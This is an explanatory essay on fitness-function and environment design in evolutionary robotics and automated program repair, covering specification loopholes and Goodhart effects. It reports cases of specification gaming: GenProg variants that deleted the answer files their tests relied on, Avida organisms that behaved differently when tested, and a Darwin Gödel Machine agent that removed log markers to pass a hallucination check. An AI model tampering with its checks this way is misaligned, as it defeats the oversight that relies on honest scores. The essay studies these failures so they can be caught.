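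An observer scoring the robots by distance would therefore have rejected the best hunters. It is less certain what selection on distance would have produced in this arena, because Floreano and colleagues measured distance but did not select robots by it. They report that not all of Cliff and Miller's runs yielded successful pursuers and evaders, but those robots differed from theirs in too many other ways to attribute the failures to the score.

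Time to contact depends on the opponent, so a predator's score can rise because it hunts better or because the current prey are worse. To separate these causes, Floreano and colleagues held a "Master Tournament", in which the best robot of each generation met the best opponents of every generation. In simulation, later robots were not reliably better than earlier ones. Robots also lost abilities that were not being tested. After generation 20, the physical predators did worse for a while because they had lost the ability to avoid walls, which they had not needed for several generations. One remedy is to test each new robot against all the best opponents so far, which Floreano and colleagues report gives steady progress.

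### Whose performance to score

So far each score has measured one robot's performance, but a warehouse would use a fleet. A robot scored on its own deliveries can raise its score by shoving the others away from the shelves. Nelson and colleagues describe the same possibility for robots that compete to reach a goal.

Poultry breeders have faced this problem in live animals. A hen that lays well in a crowded cage may do so partly at the expense of the others. In a breeding experiment with White Leghorns that began in 1982, Muir housed each sire's family together in a cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on how the cage performed (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper on the birds' behaviour, say the birds were selected for survival and egg production.

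| Selected line, in multiple-bird cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the gain in eggs came from hens living longer. Survival time doubled, while the daily laying rate rose by less than a third. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, and Muir found that speed the most surprising result.

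An invented example shows why the unit of scoring can matter. A cage of nine peaceful hens produces 1,800 eggs, 200 from each hen. If one of the nine is aggressive, she lays 220 but the other eight lay only 190 each, so the cage produces 1,740. A breeder who scores individual hens will breed from the aggressive hen, while one who scores cages will reject her family.

In Muir's experiment, hens selected by group came to survive about as well with other hens as unselected hens did when caged alone, 9.1 per cent of which died in a year. The experiment had no line selected by individual, so it does not prove that individual selection fails.

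A group score also has a drawback: it gives less information about each member, so a bad hen in a good cage scores too well. Muir reduced this problem by caging relatives together, so that a cage's result reflected genes its members shared. An engineer can go further and fill the simulated warehouse with robots that all have the same genome. The fleet's total is then a score for that genome, and a tendency to shove other robots lowers it whenever shoving loses the fleet more boxes than it gains.

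### When every early agent scores zero

The number of boxes a fleet delivers matches the intended goal about as closely as a simulated score can. But robots with random controllers don't deliver boxes. If every robot in the first generation scores zero, the program can't rank them, and the population drifts at random. Roboticists call this the bootstrap problem.

Suppose one random controller in 100,000 can deliver a box, and one in 50 can pick one up. A population of 100 random controllers then has a 0.1 per cent chance of including one that can deliver a box, and even over 100 equally random generations the chance is only about 10 per cent. The chance that the first generation includes a controller that can pick up a box is 87 per cent. Awarding points for picking up boxes would therefore let selection favour some controllers over others almost at once. Lenski and colleagues likewise found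 that in Avida the hardest operation never evolved unless simpler ones also earned energy.

Awarding points for intermediate steps rewards the designer's idea of how to do the job. A robot that pushes boxes along the floor might be better than one that lifts them, but it would miss any points awarded for picking up a box. Scoring steps gets evolution started, which scoring only the result may never do, but it narrows the range of methods evolution can find.

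*Beyond black-box optimization* (Doncieux and Mouret, 2014) divides the pressures that designers add to a basic score into "goal refiners", which change what counts as a good solution, and "process helpers", which only make a good solution easier to find. Some of each kind use knowledge about the task and some don't. In *From Evolutionary Robotics to Developmental Robotics* (Doncieux, 2014), one process helper is a reward for behaving differently from the rest of the population, which keeps the search from settling too early on one kind of robot. One goal refiner is a preference for controllers that should also work on the physical robot. Neither requires the designer to know how to solve the task.

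A term the designer adds as a helper can change the goal. Say the engineer gives ten points for each delivered box and adds one point for each pick-up. A robot that delivers three boxes scores 33, while one that lifts and drops the same box 40 times scores 40. Avida's rule that an operation earns its reward only once would prevent this particular problem.

A more general solution is to keep the helper score out of the sum. In multi-objective selection, the program records pick-ups and deliveries as separate scores and favours a robot if no other robot does at least as well on both and better on at least one. The box-dropper can stay in the population, but so can the robot that delivers, and the engineer makes the final choice by deliveries alone. Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, demonstrate the benefits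 of separate objectives in maze navigation, flocking and a task that robots can only do together. They recommend extra objectives to guide the early phases of evolution, and note that with separate objectives the designer doesn't have to fix the weights in advance. However, robots that are good only at the helper task take up some places in the population.

The designer can also change the score over time. Nelson and colleagues suggest using a tailored score until the robots can do the whole task, even if badly, then scoring only the result and letting the robots compete with one another, so that the task keeps getting harder. Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen (2015), in *Evolution of Hybrid Robotic Controllers for Complex Tasks*, instead divide the task repeatedly until each piece is easy enough to evolve or program by hand. This makes getting evolution started much easier, but it means a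 person decides how the parts of the behaviour fit together.

For the warehouse, it would be sensible to try the result-only score first and add a helper only if the whole population keeps scoring zero, because designers can overestimate how much guidance evolution needs. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada removed constraints on the robot's interaction with its surroundings that they had used in a preliminary experiment. The robots evolved to find a battery charger and return to it periodically, and they developed an internal map of the arena that nobody had designed.

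## Designing the environment in which agents are tested

The shape of the corridor, rather than their score, led Floreano and Mondada's robots to explore it. The fitness function sets how many points a behaviour earns, while the environment determines which behaviours are possible and how often each one earns points. After choosing a score for the warehouse robot, an engineer still has to choose the shelves, deliveries and physics, and these choices can matter as much as the scoring formula.

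### Three fitness functions in three labyrinths

In *Nature versus Nurture in Evolutionary Computation*, Wales, Wells and Meeden varied the score and the environment together. They simulated a Khepera, the small two-wheeled robot from the corridor experiment, in three labyrinths, each a winding passage without branches. The simplest had passages of equal width and only right-angled turns. Another added a dead end, where the robot had to turn round. The hardest had turns at several angles and passages of uneven width.

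| Fitness function | What earned points | How the evolved robots did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensory state | Equal sensor readings on both sides, speed and straightness, minus collisions | Few completed a labyrinth |
| Behaviour | Speed and straightness, minus collisions | Did well in all three labyrinths if they had evolved in the angled one |
| Task | Share of the labyrinth's floor covered | Did consistently well only in the right-angled labyrinth |

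Wales and colleagues ran each of the nine combinations four times, with 30 robots and 300 generations per run. Each robot drove for 300 simulated seconds, long enough for two laps. The researchers then tested the best neural network from each run four times in each of the three labyrinths, and counted a test as a success only if the robot travelled the whole path.

Only the behaviour score combined with the angled labyrinth produced robots that generalised. They could even handle the dead end, which they had never met. Under the same score, robots from the other two labyrinths often turned right round at an ordinary bend, and some then shuttled back and forth along a single straight section. Wales and colleagues suspect that this is because a robot that meets only turns of 90 or 180 degrees can turn by a fixed amount without reading its sensors, whereas one that meets many angles has to keep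 reading them while it turns. Reading the sensors throughout the turn also works in a dead end. The explanation is plausible, but they did not examine the networks to confirm it.

Robots rewarded for covering ground wove from side to side. The program measured coverage by dividing the floor into squares and marking the square at the robot's current position as visited. The robot was 60 units wide and the squares were 30, so driving straight down a passage left some squares unmarked even though the robot's body had passed over them. Weaving marked some of those squares. Other robots stayed close to the walls and moved too slowly to finish the path.

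Outside the right-angled labyrinth, these robots mostly failed by getting stuck in corners. Right-angled turns were the most common kind in all three labyrinths, so a robot that could handle only these lost little of its score. How often a feature appears in the environment therefore acts like a weight in the fitness function. If one warehouse aisle in 50 has a ramp, a robot that can't climb ramps will still score well. A score based only on results leaves more of this weighting to the environment than one that prescribes behaviour. Wales and colleagues saw hints that the coverage score produces more robust robots when runs are longer, the population is larger and the environment is more complex.

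Four runs per combination are too few to rank the nine combinations. Only one of the four networks evolved with the sensory-state score in the right-angled labyrinth ever completed a labyrinth, so its equal success in all three is weak evidence that the score generalises. Testing the same network again shows how reliable that network is, but not much about what the next evolutionary run would produce. If one run in four succeeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 1 to 81 per cent. Even if all four succeeded, a true rate of 40 per cent would still be possible. The different ways the robots failed are better evidence that the environment changes what a score selects.

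### Food, poison and an accidental pattern

A pattern in the environment can make the skill the designer wants unnecessary. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) studied whether evolved networks could learn new things without forgetting old ones. Agents met food items one at a time and had to decide whether to eat each one. Eating nutritious food triggered a reward signal, and eating poison triggered a punishment signal. The set of poisonous items changed every lifetime, so evolution could not build the answers into the network and agents had to learn them by eating.

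Lehman and colleagues report that the high-scoring networks that evolved at first had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. They appeared to identify poisonous items without perceiving them. This was possible because food and poison were always presented alternately, so a network could make every choice correctly by reversing its most recent reward, which made it alternate between eating and refusing regardless of the item in front of it. The score was accurate, since the agents ate the food and avoided the poison, but the environment let them do so without learning.

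The remedy was to present the items in random order. In the published design, an agent sees two nutritious and two poisonous items on each simulated day. The set of items changes with the season, every five days, and a lifetime lasts six seasons, or 120 decisions. Ellefsen and colleagues averaged each agent's performance over four random lifetimes during evolution and over 80 in the final test, so that an agent could not win by happening to suit one assignment of nutritious and poisonous items.

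Even a shuffled order can contain a usable pattern. After a nutritious item, two of the three items left that day are poisonous. An agent that somehow knew whether the last item was nutritious or poisonous, and always guessed the opposite, would be right two times in three within a day and half the time between days, or 62.5 per cent overall. This did little harm here, because an agent that remembers the items can do much better. If the intended skill is hard to evolve, however, agents using such a shortcut could dominate the population for a long time. Drawing each item independently, with equal odds of food and poison, would remove the pattern.

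### Free energy and impossible brakes

Simulated physics can contain unintended answers too. Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts very fast and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's simulator at first used Euler's method, which calculates motion in short time steps and assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. For a part that swings like a weight on a frictionless spring, this assumption adds energy. If the part swings *f* times a second and a step lasts *h* seconds, each step multiplies its energy by

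1 + (2π*fh*)²

With steps of a hundredth of a second, a part that swings once a second gains 0.4 per cent more energy per step, and one that swings five times a second gains almost 10 per cent. The error is negligible for ordinary movement, but selection for speed favours creatures that make it large. Sims's jumping creatures benefited from a different fault, in which the collision code threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way.

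In a later project by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the size of a robot's body affected how accurately it was simulated. The robots were soft and made of cells, and the simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells, which made the time steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed these cells up hard, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. To prevent this, Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

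The computer scientist Robert Feldt used a simulator to evolve programs that control the brake for stopping aircraft on a runway. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the program decides how hard to brake the drums from which the cable's tape unrolls. Feldt expected evolution to need many generations, but programs with almost perfect scores appeared at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked hard enough to tear a real aircraft apart. But the number representing the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator sometimes registered no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

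Feldt noticed the fault because the score was too good for such a hard problem. That is a useful warning sign but not a dependable one, because a fault that raised scores by 5 per cent would have looked like progress. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, calls the evaluation environment "a single point of failure". Feldt set out to evolve many different brake programs that could outvote one another's mistakes, but voting cannot correct a mistake that they all acquired from the same simulator.

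### What to vary

The engineer with the warehouse robot should vary whatever will vary in use. If every trial starts at the loading bay facing north, a controller that always drives 12 metres forward and turns left can score perfectly without using its sensors. That controller will fail if starting positions and directions are random. Different shelf layouts prevent the robots from memorising a route, and a random order of deliveries prevents the pattern that misled Ellefsen and colleagues. Engineers also add noise to sensors and motors, mainly so that behaviour carries over to real robots.

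Each feature that varies multiplies the number of possible trials. Ten layouts, ten starting positions and ten delivery orders make 1,000 combinations, and a fourth feature with ten settings raises that to 10,000. Testing every robot on all of them is rarely feasible, so the program has to use a sample of them.

Feldt's published experiment shows that a small sample of tests can miss failures. Each program had to stop aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres and without excessive force. During evolution, the simulator tested each program on only 25 landings. Feldt then tested the best program from each of 80 runs on 10,000 landings. These programs failed 13 per cent of the landings on average, with individual failure rates ranging from 3.9 to 36 per cent.

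In half of those runs, the 25 landings formed an even grid of weights and speeds. In the other half, Feldt's system drew them at random at the start of the run. According to Feldt's published failure counts, programs evolved on the grid failed 14.9 per cent of the later tests on average, and those evolved on random landings failed 11.1 per cent. This is only moderate evidence for random sampling, because individual results varied widely and Feldt also changed seven other settings, though in a balanced way across the runs. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) maps where the evolved programs went wrong. They often braked light, fast aircraft too hard for the pilot and failed to stop the heaviest fast ones in time. An engineer could then add more landings of those kinds to the next run.

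Developers can add variety to an agent's environments without adding trials. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) describes a system that builds three-dimensional worlds for training AI agents to navigate. Its developers spread a fixed total of 200 training episodes over anything from 1 to 30 environments. As the number of environments grew, the success rate of their largest model in unfamiliar environments rose by 5.5 percentage points.

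### What to hold fixed

Anything that never changes in use can stay fixed in the simulation. If the robots will work in only one warehouse, with their charger always in the same corner, they can evolve to rely on that location. Varying it would force them to evolve a search ability they don't need. However, if the company later moves the charger, the robots may fail to find it.

All the robots in one generation should also face the same sample of trials. Suppose a robot can deliver a box in 70 per cent of possible layouts. If the program tests it on four random layouts, its score will typically be off by about 23 percentage points, and a worse robot given easier layouts may well beat it. With 80 layouts the typical error falls to about 5 points, but the test takes 20 times as long. Giving every robot the same four layouts removes much of the luck from the comparison without adding any trials.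 Drawing new layouts for the next generation keeps the population from adapting to those four.

The accuracy of the test should not depend on the robot. In Cheney's simulator it did, because the time step was based on the number of cells in the robot. If a complex robot needs a finer simulation than a simple one, the program can set a maximum time step that applies to both.

### Which physical limits to enforce

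Engineers usually remember the limits that make a task hard, such as the weight of a box, but forget those that no human designer would think of breaking. For example, motors need a maximum force and speed, bodies need a minimum size, and solid objects must not pass through one another. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that put all the atoms at the same point, because the physicists' energy model did not rule this out. After the physicists patched the model, the search broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

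Patching faults one at a time can go on indefinitely, so it helps to check for violations of physical limits that hold whatever the agent does. A walking robot cannot gain more energy than its motors and any fall have supplied. An aircraft that lands at 100 metres per second and stops within 335 metres must slow down at an average of at least 1.5 times the acceleration of gravity. If a simulator records a successful stop with no force, the simulation is wrong, and a few lines of code can reject the trial even if nobody knows the cause. These checks won't catch an agent that exploits a small inaccuracy while staying within the limits.

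A simulator also doesn't have to include everything. Feldt's simulator left out the inertia of the hydraulics and the elasticity of the tape. Such omissions are safe if the evolved programs behave much the same with and without the omitted effects, which is hard to know before testing on real equipment.

### What each choice costs in computing time

If every robot in the labyrinth experiment drove once per generation, one run contained 750 hours of simulated driving, and all 36 runs together contained about three years of it. Feldt's runs each used 1,000 programs, 200 generations and 25 landings per program, which makes 5 million simulated landings per run and 400 million in total. They took five days. With 10,000 landings per program, they would have taken about five and a half years.

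| Choice | Effect on computing time |
| --- | --- |
| Test each robot in 25 layouts instead of one | 25 times as long |
| Spread the same number of trials over more layouts | No more simulation, but somebody has to build the layouts |
| Give all robots in a generation the same trials | None |
| Halve the time step | Twice as long |
| Reject trials with impossible energies or forces | Very little |
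| Test only the winner of each run on 10,000 cases | 0.2 per cent extra in Feldt's experiment |

With Euler's method, halving the time step doubles the number of steps but only about halves the energy that a slowly swinging part gains per second. Sims's final simulator used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step accordingly. The method in the last row of the table gives the most benefit for the resources it uses, but it is applied too late to influence selection, so the engineer can learn that a winner is fragile without getting a better one.

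### Worlds written by language models

Building varied environments by hand is slow. Feldt suggested in 1999 that test cases could evolve alongside the programs they test. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) does this with a large language model that writes both the environments and the policies, which are the programs that control the agent. In each round, the model writes several variants of the current policy, and the system keeps the one that does best in the newest environment. The model then writes several variants of the environment, and the system keeps the one in which the policies do worst. The environments grow from empty grids into mazes with locked doors, and from empty roads into streets full of erratic drivers.

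Keeping only the latest policy causes forgetting, as with the robot predators that lost the ability to avoid walls. COvolve therefore keeps every policy and chooses one at random at the start of each episode. If *m*ᵢⱼ is the success rate of policy *i* in environment *j*, the system chooses the probabilities *p*ᵢ that maximise the success rate in the worst environment:

max over *p* of min over *j* of Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*m*ᵢⱼ

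Suppose an old policy succeeds in 100 per cent of episodes in an old maze and 20 per cent in a new one, while a new policy succeeds in 40 and 90 per cent. The old policy's worst result is 20 per cent, and the new policy's is 40 per cent. Using the old policy 38 per cent of the time and the new one 62 per cent gives a success rate of about 63 per cent in both mazes. Finding this mix requires a table of success rates, which takes 100 episodes for every pair of policy and environment. Ten policies and ten environments therefore require 10,000 episodes, and twenty of each require 40,000.

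Sygkounas and colleagues tested the resulting policies in environments that the evolutionary process had not used. In a driving simulator's second town, the mixture averaged 0.71 out of 1, the latest policy alone 0.62, and an equal mixture of all policies 0.13. The mixture and the latest policy both scored 1.00 in three standard mazes, but these were much easier than the evolved ones. The figures come from only two evolutionary runs, so the mixture's 0.09 lead over the latest policy in the second town is uncertain. The evidence for making environments gradually harder is stronger, because the language model consistently failed when it had to write a policy directly for the hardest environment in each domain.

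*SimWorld Studio* reports a similar benefit with a different kind of learner, a language model that writes itself rules after failed attempts. A coding agent builds the worlds and makes the routes longer and more cluttered whenever the learner masters the current level. After training this way, the learner succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes on a separate navigation test, compared with 72 per cent after training at a fixed difficulty and 50 per cent without training. The worlds also needed checking, because the coding agent's scenes scored 0.16 out of 1 for quality without special tools or checks. Tools raised the score to 0.45, and automatic checks for faults such as colliding objects added another 0.10.

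Difficulty has to stay within a range, however. *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), in which a model redesigns its own training environment between stages, warns that environments that are too hard can leave nothing to learn from, while ones that are too easy stop producing improvement. COvolve keeps the environments in which its policies do worst, a criterion that favors impossible ones, such as a maze without an exit. Sygkounas and colleagues prevent this with hand-written functions that guarantee a solution exists, so a person still decides what counts as a fair test. They suggest selecting instead for regret, the difference between what the current policy achieves and what the best possible policy would achieve. Regret is zero in a maze that no policy can solve, so this criterion would not favor such a maze.

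## Finding and closing loopholes in a fitness function

The three-metre column won its walking contest because of a fault in the score. It really did move its centre of mass 1.5 metres, so it would have won even in a perfect simulator. Designers often discover such faults only by evolving a population and looking at the winners. They then change the score or the trial and run evolution again, sometimes several times.

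### Creatures that fell instead of walking

Sims scored land creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, tall creatures evolved that moved by falling, and some also somersaulted, which kept them moving for longer. To close this loophole, Sims first ran each creature without muscle force or friction until its centre of mass had sunk to a stable low point, so that a tall body had no height left to turn into speed when the measurement began.

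A narrower repair would have subtracted the starting height of the centre of mass from the distance covered. In the warehouse example, the column's score would drop from 1.5 metres to zero, while a walker whose centre of mass starts 20 centimetres up would drop only from 0.9 metres to 0.7. But a column that somersaults can travel further than the starting height of its centre of mass, so it would still earn points. Sims's repair removed the stored energy that both falling and somersaulting depend on.

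The repair also changes the test for robots that can already walk. A legged robot slumps to the floor while its motors are off and then has to get up before it can walk. A warehouse robot would normally start on its feet, so the engineer would be selecting for a skill the job may not require.

### Towers and somersaults instead of jumps

Peter Krcah of Charles University in Prague built on Sims's work with a different simulator and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved. If a jumper's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, the jumper scores about 14.5 centimetres. A uniform block 30 centimetres tall scores 15 centimetres by standing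 still.

Krcah then changed the score to the maximum height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Some of the creatures that evolved were extremely tall and scored almost ten times as high as before. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they weren't jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole, which was the block being tracked, off the ground, then fell head first and swung the foot up into the air.

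The table compares Krcah's two scores with a third possible score, the gap between the ground and the body's lowest part at that moment. The jumper's size and leap are from Krcah's experiment, and the other bodies are invented.

| Creature | Greatest height of centre of gravity | Greatest height of the block that started lowest | Greatest gap under the whole body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jumper, 15 cm tall | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
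| Motionless tower, 60 cm tall | 30 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Top-heavy pole, 70 cm tall, flips over | 60 cm | About 70 cm | Close to 0 |

If *h*ᵦ(*t*) is the height of block *b* at time *t*, Krcah's second score was the maximum of *h*ᵦ(*t*) over time for one fixed block. The third is

max over *t* of min over *b* of *h*ᵦ(*t*)

The second score works only if the lowest block stays the lowest, which it doesn't when a creature turns over. The third score requires the whole body to leave the ground, as a jump does, but it would still reward a creature that a simulator fault threw into the air. Lehman and colleagues don't report how Krcah dealt with the somersaults.

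The scores alone would not have exposed the problem, because a real breakthrough could also produce a tenfold improvement. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly. With 300 creatures per generation, 100 generations and ten-second trials, watching every trial would take 83 hours, but watching only the best creature of each generation would take 17 minutes. The program can also record a measure that selection doesn't use, such as how long the whole body is off the ground. Researchers can then inspect any creature that has a record score but spends almost no time in the air.

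### Programs that passed their tests without working

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs. It starts with the program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. It makes variants by deleting, copying and moving pieces of the existing code, scores each variant by how many tests it passes, and stops when one passes them all.

One early subject was a small web server with a security hole in its code for handling POST requests, which browsers use to send data. In *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) recalls that GenProg, which Weimer helped to create, closed the hole by removing support for POST requests. None of the five tests of normal behaviour used a POST request. Adding a sixth test led to what Weimer calls a high-quality repair.

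When MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked that the output was sorted. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another project, the tests limited each program's processor time to catch programs that would run forever. Some variants slept forever instead, which used no processor time.

Other tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, although the programs were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and without them the test gave every program full marks. Because all the scores were the same, selection could no longer favor better programs. Storing the answers where programs can't write to them would prevent this, but a better fitness formula would not.

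Weimer suggests asking, before using any test for repair, whether an empty program, one that loops forever, or one that always crashes could pass it. A mismatch between two pieces of test software once caused crashes to count as passes. Checking takes minutes, and roboticists could likewise score a robot that stands still. A motionless tower would have exposed the fault in Krcah's first score, but not the fault in the second, which gives a tower zero.

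### What experts forget to ask for

The people who wrote the sorting test knew that a sorted list should contain the original numbers, but they didn't think to check for this. Lehman and colleagues describe three projects in which specialists left out requirements that were just as obvious to them.

An evolved system of lenses performed twice as well as two families of designs that an earlier paper had identified as probably optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. An upper limit on thickness would rule this out. Selection may push designs right up to that limit, though, so the limit has to be a thickness the engineer would accept.

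William Punch was working with physicists to find a new structure similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. The physicists had vetted their energy model well, but it allowed all the carbon atoms to share one point. Presumably nobody had checked arrangements that no physicist would propose. Random variation can produce such arrangements, so a model used for evolution has to be right about them too.

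Marc Schoenauer's project used the echoes of controlled explosions to infer what lay underground. The fitness function was a standard geological criterion based on how the waves line up. Evolution produced layouts with very high scores, which delighted the experimenters until an expert saw that the layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" would accept. The experimenters had looked at the scores, and perhaps at the layouts too, without seeing anything wrong. Unlike the somersaulting pole's failure to jump, this fault took a specialist to recognise.

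Experts can probably reject a bad result and explain what is wrong with it more easily than they can list all their assumptions before the first run. Such a list has no obvious end. If so, the engineer should show them early winners instead of waiting for the final design. Lehman and colleagues similarly observe that unacceptable results can lead to a more explicit understanding of the problem.

### How often loopholes occur

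These cases come mostly from the 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues published, and nobody counted the projects that had nothing to report. If each of the 90 submissions came from a different project and the field had run 1,000 projects, 9 per cent of them would have produced a story. With 100,000 projects, the figure would be 0.09 per cent. Some of the stories describe good solutions that the researchers hadn't expected, rather than loopholes.

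The organisers asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and made the contributors of the chosen ones co-authors, which favours striking cases. But loopholes may also be more common than the published record suggests, because papers usually report only the final, successful experiments and researchers can't report loopholes they never noticed. Sims links to a video of "bloopers" in which creatures cheat in unexpected ways, but most researchers leave no such record. Lehman and colleagues propose surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them, which would help but would still miss unnoticed loopholes.

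*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches that GenProg, a program repair system, had produced for a set of 105 defects.

| GenProg's results | Defects |
| --- | --- |
| In the study | 105 |
| Fixed, according to the original report | 55 |
| With a patch that gives correct output on the original test inputs | 18 |
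| With a correct patch | 2 |

The drop from 55 to 18 came from errors in the testing software. Some tests, for example, checked only that a program ended without reporting an error, whatever its output. The drop from 18 to 2 came from tests that covered too little. Of the 110 patches that gave correct output on the test inputs, 104 were equivalent to deleting some of the program's functionality, as with the web server.

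By Qi and colleagues' analysis, 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to the software, not bugs. The figures also come from one system and one set of C programs, so they are weak evidence about robots. Evolution is not the main cause of the incorrect patches. RSRepair, a similar system that searches at random, reportedly fixed 24 of the same defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only two. Any search that accepts whatever passes a weak test is likely to have this problem.

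*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), written by GenProg's creators, accepts the criticism that tests are always partial and that some wrong program can always satisfy them. But it calls it too strict to demand that a patch match the fix a human developer wrote. Whether a deletion exploits a loophole depends on whether anyone needs what it deleted. For example, one GenProg patch deleted a faulty loop from a server program, which limited the server to 127 kinds of request tag. The program defines only 30, so in practice the patch behaved exactly like the human fix.

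### Whether repair converges

Adding a requirement to a set of pass-or-fail tests can only reduce the number of programs that pass. For sorting, a few added requirements are enough to define the goal. If the testers reject empty output, a program that always prints a single zero still passes. If they also require the right number of items, a program can print that many zeros. Once they require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, the definition of sorting is complete. A program that meets it for every possible input sorts correctly. The remaining risk is that the tests try only some inputs.

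Nobody has a comparable definition of walking or of a believable rock layer. Repairs to a numerical score are also less predictable than extra tests, because they can reward behaviour that the old score didn't. For example, a top-heavy pole gained nothing by flipping over under Krcah's first score, but flipping was the best thing it could do under the second.

Several loopholes were closed for good, or at least nobody reported another. Sims evolved creatures that walked, and Charles Ofria stopped Avida organisms from evading a test after a first repair had fallen short. Lehman and colleagues report that in their program-repair cases, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour always led to working programs eventually.

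The later evidence on GenProg is less encouraging. Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and repeated the runs that had produced incorrect patches. GenProg then found no patches. The added tests closed the known loopholes but did not make a correct repair easier to find.

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. GenProg may be unable to generate a correct patch for these defects, in which case no test could select one. The score may also give too little guidance. Most of the defects caused only one test to fail, so a variant halfway to a correct repair scored no better than the original program. This is the bootstrap problem again, except that scores are stuck near the top of the scale instead of at zero. An engineer whose population stops improving after a repair should therefore check whether the agents can do the task at all and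 whether partial success raises the score, before concluding that the new score is wrong.

Repair can also end because people give up, as Punch's physicists did after patching their model once. No one knows whether further patches would have led to the structure they wanted. Each would have taken more of their time, and they could not estimate how many faults were left.

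## Why stronger selection on an imperfect measure can miss the goal

Even after the engineer closes every known loophole in the warehouse robot's score, the score will still contain some error. The engineer must also decide how strongly to select, for instance whether to keep the best of 10 robots or the best of 1,000. Whether stronger selection produces a better robot depends on how the remaining error is related to the goal.

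### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds of Goodhart effect, in which optimising a proxy breaks its statistical relationship with the goal. Examples of all four have been found in evolved agents.

Regressional effects come from ordinary measurement error, so they occur with any inexact measure. A robot that does well on four random layouts may be good or may have been given easy layouts, so a program that picks high scorers selects for luck as well as quality. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) describes the same problem in methods that maintain a collection of varied solutions, where a solution overrated by one lucky test can get a place it doesn't deserve.

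Extremal effects occur when selection reaches candidates so unusual that the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the measure is a simplification whose error is small in the ordinary range but large outside it. Sims's first physics simulator was accurate enough for slow limbs but not for the fast twitching that his swimmers evolved. Other times the relationship changes abruptly at a boundary, as when Feldt's brake programs pulled so hard that the stored value for the force rolled over to zero. Similarly, height was a fair measure of jumping in Krcah's experiment until towers evolved. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls extremal effects harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

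Causal effects occur when an intervention changes how the measure and the goal are connected. The crudest intervention sets the measure directly, as when a teacher alters grades. Evolved software can do this too. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents modify their own code and a program keeps the successful versions. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* reports that one descendant got a perfect score on a test that checked for made-up tool use by removing the log markers the test relied on.

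Adversarial effects involve another party with a different goal. The Avida organisms that stopped replicating during Ofria's tests are a near example. They had no intentions, but their world favoured replication and the test penalised it, so the organisms that spread were those that stopped replicating only when tested.

### The best of 10 and the best of 1,000

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Let a robot's goal value *G* and its measurement error *E* be independent standard normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the score be *S* = *G* + *E*. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. Since *G* and *E* vary equally, half of any score is on average goal value:

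E[*G* | *S* = *s*] = *s*/2

The highest of 10 standard normal values averages 1.54, so the highest-scoring of 10 robots has an expected score of 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18, and an expected goal value of 1.09. The highest of 1,000 such values averages 3.24, so with 1,000 robots the expected score rises to 4.58 and the expected goal value to 2.29.

The gap between score and goal value has more than doubled, from 1.09 to 2.29, so an engineer who takes scores at face value will overestimate the robot by more after strong selection than after weak selection. But the robot is also twice as far above average as before. A perfect measure would have given 1.54 and 3.24, so the error removes 29 per cent of the possible gain at either strength.

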